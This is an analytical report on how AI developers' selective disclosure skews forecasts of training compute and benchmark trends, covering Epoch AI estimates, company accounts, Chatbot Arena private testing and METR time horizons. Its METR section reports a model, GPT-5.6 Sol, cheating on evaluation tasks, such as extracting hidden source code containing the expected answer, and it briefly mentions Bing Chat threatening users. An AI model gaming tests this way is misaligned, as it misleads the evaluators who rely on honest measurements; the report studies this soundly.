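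For normally distributed values, Smith shows that the probability of disclosure in this model depends on neither the average nor the spread. A company that everyone knows to be strong is no more likely to publish than a weak one, because investors expect more of it. Similarly, if investors expect results to grow at the trend rate, the disclosure threshold rises at the same rate and the fitted slope stays correct. With p at 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the developer hides about a quarter of its results every year, and the published mean is too high by the same 0.22 each year. If the developer began hiding disappointing results only in the sixth year of an eight-year series that grows by 0.6 a year, the fitted slope would rise to 0.64.

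Milgrom considered a different obstacle, a buyer who can take in only k of the N facts the seller knows, so the seller reports the k most favourable. A developer that can run dozens of tests but has room for only a few in its announcement is in a similar position. The best of five equally informative results will on average lie 1.16 standard deviations above the model's typical performance, and the best of twenty will lie 1.87 above it. Headline scores would therefore rise as the number of available tests grew, even if the models did not improve. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one, but an analyst who plots the published scores unadjusted does not.

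### From the motive to the direction of bias

Everyone agrees that a higher benchmark score is better. When a developer starts to conceal its lead, the record loses high values and growth looks too slow, whereas starting to conceal disappointing scores removes low values and makes growth look too fast.

A company may also stop publishing a whole class of figures for reasons unrelated to what the later values would be. Its unpublished figures then continue along its own trend, so the cutoff biases a fitted trend only by changing which developers remain in the data.

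Compute is harder to interpret because it is an input. Grossman's argument requires buyers to agree on a ranking of qualities, since they can infer the worst from silence only if they know which end of the scale is worst. People don't agree on how to rank compute figures. A low figure may mean that the developer could not afford a larger run, or that it needed less compute to reach the same performance. Investors may take a high figure as a sign of the developer's resources, or as evidence that it spent heavily for a modest gain. The table shows how apparent growth changes when a developer begins to hide scores or compute partway through a series.

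| What the developer conceals | Growth in scores, if it hides scores | Growth in compute, if it hides compute |
|---|---|---|
| A lead gained with unusually large runs | Too slow | Too slow |
| A lead gained through efficient methods | Too slow | Too fast |
| A weak model from an unusually small run | Too fast | Too fast |
| A weak model from an unusually large run | Too fast | Too slow |
| All figures after a date chosen for unrelated reasons | No tilt | No tilt |

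Even an outsider who knew that a developer was protecting a lead would not know which way the compute series was biased. The model's benchmark scores would not reveal this either, because a larger run and a better method can produce the same score. Analysts who estimate compute from scores have to assume that the developer was about as efficient as its peers, so they will overestimate the compute of a developer whose secret is its efficiency.

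### Evidence from other industries

Unravelling has been hard to test on modern companies because the law already requires most of the relevant disclosures, so Bourveau and colleagues studied American streetcar companies in the 1890s. In March 1895 the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, then the main source of financial news, began a quarterly supplement in which these companies could report their earnings to distant investors. No law required them to. Reporting also revealed little to local rivals, who could already judge a company's profits by watching how many passengers rode its cars.

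About 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies still silent, those with higher ratios of earnings to capital tended to start reporting first, so the average ratio in the silent group fell steadily. Unravelling therefore took nearly two years instead of happening at once. The researchers attribute the delay to companies that at first did not think through how investors would interpret their silence. Their statistical model, in which companies learn, fits the data better than one in which companies have correct expectations from the start, though they acknowledge that other models could give similar predictions.

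OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, from disclosure to silence, between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The kind of learning in the streetcar example cannot explain this change, which would require either a higher cost of publishing or a smaller reward for it. Verrecchia's model allows for a higher cost, and competition between developers is an obvious possible cause.

Studies of other industries give some support for such costs. Smith lists studies of companies that redact contracts in regulatory filings, withhold the results of individual divisions, or have managers who decline to answer questions about amounts, places and dates on calls with investors. In each case managers clearly had the information, which favours a cost of disclosure over Dye's explanation. Smith also warns that models of competition are difficult to test because slightly different assumptions lead to very different predictions.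 Managers also publish bad news more often than the standard models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

Companies also react to one another. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) recounts that when Citibank reported the level of default on its loans to developing countries, other banks made similar announcements. If AI developers imitate each other in the same way, several cutoffs close together may reflect one developer's decision and others copying it, so analysts should not count them as independent evidence about the underlying figures.

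None of these studies covers AI developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that AI companies disclose selectively. Its main example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, a web assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, which Casper and colleagues attribute to its interest in good public relations. This is a plausible case of a company hiding a disappointing result, but they infer the motive from the lack of a report and do not test other explanations.

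### The reasons developers give

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's compute in 2023. Anthropic gave similar reasons in November 2026, after redacting a report by METR on how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called the decision a trade-off. METR said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

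OpenAI made the opposite choice that month with a different kind of figure, when Jakub Pachocki published the company's internal record of log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text it was not trained on. In the post, OpenAI conceded that the numbers give competitors a clearer view of its position, but judged the industry's need for shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits expressed partly in this measure, which they could not do if each kept its values secret.

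Both companies therefore appeal to safety, one to explain why it withheld figures and the other to explain why it published them. These positions are compatible because a log-perplexity value shows how good a model is but not how to build it. But a forecaster cannot tell from an appeal to safety alone whether the missing values are high or low. McCandlish's explanation is more informative because a roadmap is worth hiding only if it works, so his reasons imply that the redacted material concerned something that had succeeded. METR, which saw that material, also judged that an earlier public report by Anthropic had understated the acceleration.

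These statements come from companies with an interest in how people receive them, and they may leave out other motives. OpenAI's series shows a steep improvement in 2026, so Verrecchia's model would predict that OpenAI would publish it even if the company cared nothing for safety. If OpenAI kept publishing after its progress slowed or a rival overtook it, that would be stronger evidence for the stated reason.

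Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a summary of the model, that the cost of revealing a secret could fall as the secret ages, which would lower the threshold for disclosure. A developer that withholds compute figures only to protect its competitive position should therefore be willing to release old ones. Yet Epoch AI still has to estimate GPT-4's compute more than three years after its release. This counts slightly against competition as the whole explanation, although a company also gains little by publishing an old figure.

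A developer worried only about rivals should be willing to show its figures to outsiders who do not compete with it. Anthropic did this when it gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks, which fits McCandlish's account better than a wish to hide the figures from everyone. The best evidence of a blanket policy would be a dated internal document that covers strong and weak models alike and that the company adopted before it knew the size or results of the first affected run. An auditor with confidential access could then compare the hidden values with the earlier trend and report only whether they were above or below it.

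## Compute and spending: what is missing and how outsiders estimate it

A developer's motive for withholding a figure rarely shows whether it is high or low, so outsiders try to estimate it. They estimate training compute from hardware details or benchmark scores, and increasingly use chip sales, electrical power and company accounts to estimate spending. These methods work worst for the largest companies' newest models, which matter most to a forecast.

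### Which compute figures are missing

The most detailed account of the gaps is a single-author preprint by Costa, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. He set out to forecast AI milestones but audited the record instead when he found that the data could not support the forecast without strong assumptions. He chose his 62 systems because they were historically important or had the records he needed, and he names four known systems that he left out. His percentages therefore describe a selected sample, not the whole industry. His counts imply the following split.

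| Public record | Closed systems | Open-weight systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Training compute only | 1 | 35 | 36 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Forecasters have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven systems. Another 19 closed systems, including every closed release of 2026 in the sample, have a time horizon but no compute estimate. Open-weight models cannot fill this gap because METR has not published a horizon for any of the 35. The seven systems also cluster in time, and Costa warns that a line through them cannot show whether performance rose because of compute, algorithms, data or the method of testing.

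Even the compute figures he counts as present are often estimates. He took them from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, which republishes Epoch's series, and added figures from developers' release reports where appropriate.

The scale of METR's time horizon changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the measurement, and seven systems have results under both. Costa regressed the logarithm of the new value on the logarithm of the old one and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A slope of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left growth rates unchanged. With a slope of 1.21, a doubling on the old scale becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a trend that doubled every seven months would appear to double every 5.8 months, although the systems were the same. The slope stayed between 1.13 and 1.28 when he removed one system at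 a time. His regression treats the old values as exact, and errors in them would normally make the fitted slope too low.

His comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro gave a slope close to 1 on the logit scale, but six systems are too few to show that forecasters can join the two series with a constant adjustment. The test had about a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as small as the one he observed, barely above its 5% false alarm rate. Both comparisons could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. To detect a 10% departure, evaluators would need between 23 and 31 systems with scores on both versions, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

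Costa also measured how far the record depends on a few sources. Of the 16 sources, METR alone supplied 52 of the 71 entries. The resulting concentration index is 0.542, equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. Only six entries come from peer-reviewed publications. Costa does not criticise METR for this, and notes that its documentation made his analysis possible. His compute data have a similar weakness, since any systematic error in Epoch's methods would affect most of them.

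### Estimating a training run from its hardware

When a developer reports a model's architecture and training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Otherwise its staff multiply four quantities:

C = N × T × P × u,

where C is training compute, N is the number of chips, T is the training time in seconds and P is the peak speed of one chip. The last term, u, is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5 in large training runs, because chips lose time waiting for memory and the network.

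Epoch AI illustrates the formula with ImageGPT, a 2020 image model from OpenAI. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch's staff assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which the V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 0.3. The estimate is then

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25×10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

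A utilisation of 0.5 would give 1.35×10²² FLOP, so this assumption alone changes the answer by less than a factor of two.

For GPT-4, even the inputs are in doubt. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At a utilisation of 0.3 to 0.5, the run would have taken between 1.8×10²⁵ and 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch's estimate is 2.1×10²⁵. The range is narrow only because the calculation assumes that the leaked chip count and duration are correct.

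Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label to reflect such doubts. The table converts each label into months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate Epoch reports for frontier language models.

| Label | 90% interval, in either direction | Equivalent growth at 5× a year | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 8 months | Developer reports compute, or everything except utilisation |
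| Likely | 10 times | 17 months | A further detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
| Speculative | 31 times | 26 months | Analysts infer the hardware and training time from plausible ranges |

Each label describes the least certain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model's compute may therefore be better known than its label suggests.

Another Epoch AI list, from around mid-2025, covers 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses different grades and puts GPT-4 in the middle one instead of the lowest. Only one compute figure, for Inflection-2, is marked as directly reported. Nine estimates have the highest grade, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no numerical estimate, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A trend fitted to the numerical estimates leaves these eight out, which changes the mix of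 developers behind it.

This problem predates the list. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You) identified 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and another 86 that might have passed that level but lacked confirmed training details.

Sometimes the best evidence of a model's training compute is a remark about its cost. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that training used between 1.1×10²⁵ and 1.0×10²⁶ FLOP and recorded 3.4×10²⁵ as its estimate. An analyst who sees only that estimate misses the uncertainty, which spans more than a year of growth in frontier training compute.

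### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When a developer reveals too little about hardware or architecture, analysts can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI collects scores for models with known compute and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median of these estimates. Because training methods improve over time, Epoch limited the reference group to models that used compute at least as efficiently as Meta's Llama 3 family.

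To test the method, the institute left out models with known compute and then estimated that compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0. One of the largest errors was for DeepSeek-V2, which used 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP but was estimated at 4.6×10²⁴. An overestimate is expected when a developer uses compute unusually efficiently.

Every model left out in this test came from the DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama families, all of which have open weights. The average error therefore applies to developers that publish. It could be larger for closed models if their developers keep better methods secret, but nobody can measure it without the undisclosed figures.

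The method also becomes less reliable over time. Epoch AI did not apply it to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the models in the reference group, because better algorithms would have made its compute look too high. Epoch AI also did not apply it to reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. This raises their scores without any change in training compute. OpenAI introduced the first of these models in September 2024, so benchmark scores became a poor guide to compute at about the time closed developers' compute figures were becoming scarce.

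### When a past trend fills its own gaps

Some compute values in Epoch AI's database are derived from benchmark scores. Epoch AI warns users to exclude these values when they study how compute affects those scores. Users who kept them would partly rediscover the curves used to produce the estimates. The database records the method behind each estimate so that users can remove these entries.

Estimating growth over time raises the same difficulty. Epoch AI had no direct training details for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its staff started from their estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoned that Opus 4 was a larger model, and noted that it could be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. They entered 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP and marked the value as speculative. The inference from model size is reasonable, but the comparison with other new models assumes that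 Anthropic was keeping pace with them. If an analyst used this value to test whether compute was still growing, the result would partly reflect that assumption.

The invented series from earlier shows how much this can matter. Suppose the larger developer stops publishing after the fifth of its eight values, and its growth then halves from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

| Values used for the three hidden years | Fitted slope | Apparent yearly growth |
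|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.48 | 3.0× |
| Estimates halfway between the truth and the old trend | 0.54 | 3.5× |
| Old trend | 0.60 | 4.0× |

Values taken from the old trend hide the slowdown completely, while estimates that give the trend half the weight hide half of it.

The filled values also make the result look too precise, because they shrink the standard error without adding information. If the five published values scatter around their line and the analyst puts the other three exactly on it, the residual sum of squares stays the same, but the degrees of freedom rise from 3 to 6 and the sum of squared deviations of the dates rises from 10 to 42. The reported standard error of the slope is therefore multiplied by √(3/6 × 10/42), which reduces it to about 35% of its former value.

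### GPT-5 and the supposed end of scaling

Each whole-numbered GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times more training compute than the one before it. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

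The argument depends on the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In post-training, its developer improves it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

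Epoch AI estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a model with $200 million spent on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could be replaced by one with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could therefore outperform GPT-4.5 with a smaller run. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead of OpenAI's at coding.

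This is a well-reasoned inference about OpenAI's choices, not a measurement. The post gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5, and it describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

The training compute of GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Combining the low estimates with a utilisation of 0.3 gives 9×10²⁵ FLOP, and combining the high estimates with a utilisation of 0.5 gives 7×10²⁶ FLOP. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has a lower value, 6.4×10²⁵, which Epoch AI apparently derived from benchmark scores.

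The estimates may differ because GPT-4.5 performed unusually poorly for its compute, which would make an estimate from its scores too low. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used fewer chips or less time than the outside evidence suggests. The ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 is more secure if the higher estimate is right. If GPT-4.5 took several times 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 could be a large model and still rank below it. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-5 would need only about 1.7 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o to exceed it.

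Many commentators took the two releases as evidence that larger training runs were no longer worthwhile. Transformer traces this view to headlines in autumn 2024 and to the disappointing reception of GPT-4.5, and says GPT-5's smaller run then seemed to confirm it. The article argues that scaling had paused rather than ended, partly because chips were scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users. The article does not independently support Epoch's case, because its writer copy-edited Epoch's GPT-5 post and used it as a key source.

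The claim about the end of scaling also confused the compute used by the best-performing models with the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI notes that most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. Fivefold yearly growth in the largest runs would have produced an increase of about 56 times over the same period. The two series can diverge because the largest runs do not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming its rivals.

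A forecaster who estimates compute from capability, or capability from compute, must therefore decide which series to follow. OpenAI's log-perplexity record, published in November 2026, provided a partial check on this period.

### The current compute trend and its last known points

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, still reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. It calculates this rate from the five largest models at each point in time. The most recent closed frontier model with a public estimate appears to be xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025 and estimated at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that its data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The reported rate is therefore mostly evidence about growth before then.

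If the largest training runs had kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they would have reached about 4×10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. The trend would have passed 10²⁷ FLOP around December 2025, yet Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of that size until 2027. His forecast excludes post-training, so it is not strictly comparable with the trend, but it suggests that an analyst familiar with the data did not simply extrapolate from past growth.

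Gaps in supporting data can also change an estimated growth rate. Epoch AI divided compute growth since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69 times) and longer training (1.53 times). These rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, but fitting the compute data directly gave 4.2. Epoch attributes the difference to different models lacking different variables. When it used only models with all three values, the combined rate was 4.3, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the direct estimate. The gaps had a modest effect here, but Epoch could find this out only because some models had complete records.

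Only 22 models had utilisation estimates, too few for the researchers to include it. The evidence on training time is also thin. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4 times a year across 38 frontier language models. It then used its earlier estimates of algorithmic progress and hardware improvement to estimate that training runs would reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A mistaken rate in one Epoch series can therefore affect its forecast for another.

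Data-centre capacity puts an upper limit on the size of a training run when training records are missing. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. If every chip worked on one model for 100 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 5×10²⁷ FLOP. A run on the extrapolated trend is therefore just feasible at one site, but this does not show that anyone has done one.

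### From training costs to chips, power and company accounts

The 2024 study *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimated training costs model by model. It covered up to 45 models and found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. This approach requires the type and number of chips and the training time, which developers now rarely publish. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. This roughly fits its other figures, since fivefold yearly growth in compute divided by a 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 3.4. But the uncertainty in the compute trend also applies to this cost estimate.

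Analysts increasingly use figures that are harder for companies to hide, such as chip sales. Chip manufacturers report revenue even when their customers disclose little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The rate was roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in supply.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from electrical power. OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used the likely mix of chips to convert these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Electrical power roughly tripled each year, but computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt.

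Spending gives a rough check on this conversion. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical price for renting an H100, that would pay for about 910,000 chips running all year. This number is between the estimates for the start and the end of 2025. The power figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which Epoch AI thinks might add around 25%.

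Capital expenditure is easy to follow because the largest cloud companies publish it every quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, close to its projection of $155.1 billion, and projects about $770 billion for the year. This money pays for capacity that companies will use later, and much of it has little to do with frontier models.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Chip sales therefore measure frontier compute growth accurately only if the leading developers' share stays constant. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If the leaders' share keeps rising, growth in the world's stock will understate theirs.

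### Why a company's total does not give the cost of one run

Company accounts are a more direct source on the developers, but they combine several uses of the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute in its prospectus as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware separated the amounts as far as the prospectus allows.

| Anthropic's compute costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Increase |
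|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8× |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3× |
| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Not known |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.5× to 5.5× |

The last row is a range because free access could have cost anything from nothing to the maximum in each period. Spending on training and research grew faster than the company's total bill, so a forecaster who used the total would have underestimated that growth. Even the last row covers far more than one training run, since it includes experiments, abandoned runs and employees' own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes it difficult to match a contract to a particular model.

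Outsiders can estimate the difference between OpenAI's total compute spending and its spending on a single training run. In 2024 the company reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. It also recorded a $1 billion charge for research compute, which was one year's share of an expense spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the research spending $2 billion and the total for research and development $5 billion. The reported figures come from documents that OpenAI gave to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter.

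The chip counts and durations for GPT-4.5, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, imply that its final run cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the $5 billion research and development bill. Epoch AI concludes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. An analyst who treated the whole bill as the cost of the company's largest model would have overstated that cost by a factor of 4 to 38.

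If training runs took a constant share of a company's compute spending, an analyst could estimate their growth rate from the total. The case of GPT-5 suggests that the share can change quickly. Epoch AI estimates, from projections reported by The Information, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If Epoch is also right that GPT-5's final training run was smaller than that of OpenAI's previous flagship, an analyst relying on total spending over that period would have gotten both the direction and the size of the change wrong.

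## Benchmark results: series that end and models that are never scored

Benchmark scores are still plentiful, while compute figures have become scarce. But developers choose which results to publish, and a test can stop distinguishing between strong models. Some models never reach outside evaluators.

### What a developer can choose

When a developer announces a model, it decides which benchmarks to report, how to prompt the model, how much computation to allow for each answer and which version of the model to test. The developer can therefore change several terms in Costa's formula for a score without improving the model.

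Epoch AI acknowledges in the *FAQ* for its capability index that developers may pick the scores that flatter their models. To limit this problem, Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which normally publish scores even if they are unfavorable to the developer. However, Chatbot Arena, the best-known independent leaderboard, still left developers room to select scores.

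### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of their comparisons.

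Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing anonymously. They found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. They also found 10 private variants from Google and one from the start-up Reka, but none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of these variants, so they could test many and release the one that did best.

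Arena, which operates the site, denied that this was a secret privilege. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also said it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this misses the main problem, since a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest and leave the other scores unpublished. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its product.

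### Why the best of several noisy scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests N variants whose true strengths vary with standard deviation τ, and that voting noise adds an error with standard deviation s to each score. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will on average exceed the strength of a typical variant by

m√(τ² + s²),

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Part of this is a real gain, because the winning variant tends to be better than the others. The real gain is mτ²/√(τ² + s²), and the remaining ms²/√(τ² + s²) is luck.

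Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with intervals of about 21 points in either direction. If these are 95% intervals, s is about 11 points, which is the value used in the table.

| Variants tested | Luck, if all variants are identical | Total gain, if τ is 20 points | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
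| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 35 | 27 | 8 |
| 27 | 22 | 46 | 35 | 11 |

Four other models ranked between the two identical copies. Arena replied that the intervals overlap, so the scores do not differ by more than expected noise. That is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about 27% of the time. But a developer that publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

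The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, and these scored 1097 and 1059. Noise alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so some of the difference is probably real. This supports Arena's argument that private testing helps developers find their best model.

Both sides find an upward bias and disagree mainly about its size. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. Under the formula above, these figures imply total spreads of about 65 and 27 points. This inconsistency suggests that the simulated size deserves little weight, and Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would correspond to noise of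 about 5 points if the variants were identical.

Scores that an analyst records on launch day include all of the luck, which fades as visitors cast new votes. If a variant wins with 2,000 votes and receives 2,000 more after release, a score based on all 4,000 includes half of the original luck. Arena promised that if more than ten models had been in private testing in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

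New votes do not correct for a developer training its model to suit the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in their training mixtures from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on the live site.

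Like other selection effects, private testing changes the slope of a fitted trend only if it becomes stronger over time. If a developer went from privately testing one variant to testing 27 over two years, luck alone could add as much as 11 points a year to the growth in its launch scores.

Older entries can also become unreliable. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can rank two models without a direct comparison, but only if a chain of other comparisons connects them. If the operators retire too many models, fewer comparisons connect old models to new ones, and their ratings become harder to compare.

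### METR's measurement ceiling

A series can also fail for the most capable models even when no data is withheld. METR estimates how long skilled humans need for each of its tasks, then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to that time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. To estimate it well, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and longer tasks that it usually fails.

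Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's current set take humans eight hours or more, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain to measure the upper limit of its ability. The newsletter Understanding AI gives this as the reason METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide, from 5 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it attached a warning to the whole series that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

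Seven weeks later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
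| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. The LessWrong analysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates the doubling time in METR's data at about four months. At that rate, the difference between scoring rules equals about 18 months of progress.

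Discarding the attempts assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task honestly. If a model cheats mainly on tasks that are too hard for it, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to assess risk, but a forecaster cannot use the judgement as independent evidence that the trend continued, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change any conclusion as a result.

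Statistical choices also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the fitting procedure lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. With a four-month doubling time, 20% is only about six weeks of progress, but a correction that is larger for later models also lowers the slope of the trend. In the LessWrong analysis, four growth curves fitted to METR's data matched the past about equally well but diverged strongly in the future. More precise measurements of the strongest models would help to choose between the curves.

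METR's tracker had no newer horizons as of 2 September 2026. METR has since listed an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. The tracker is also missing models below its latest entry, including Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

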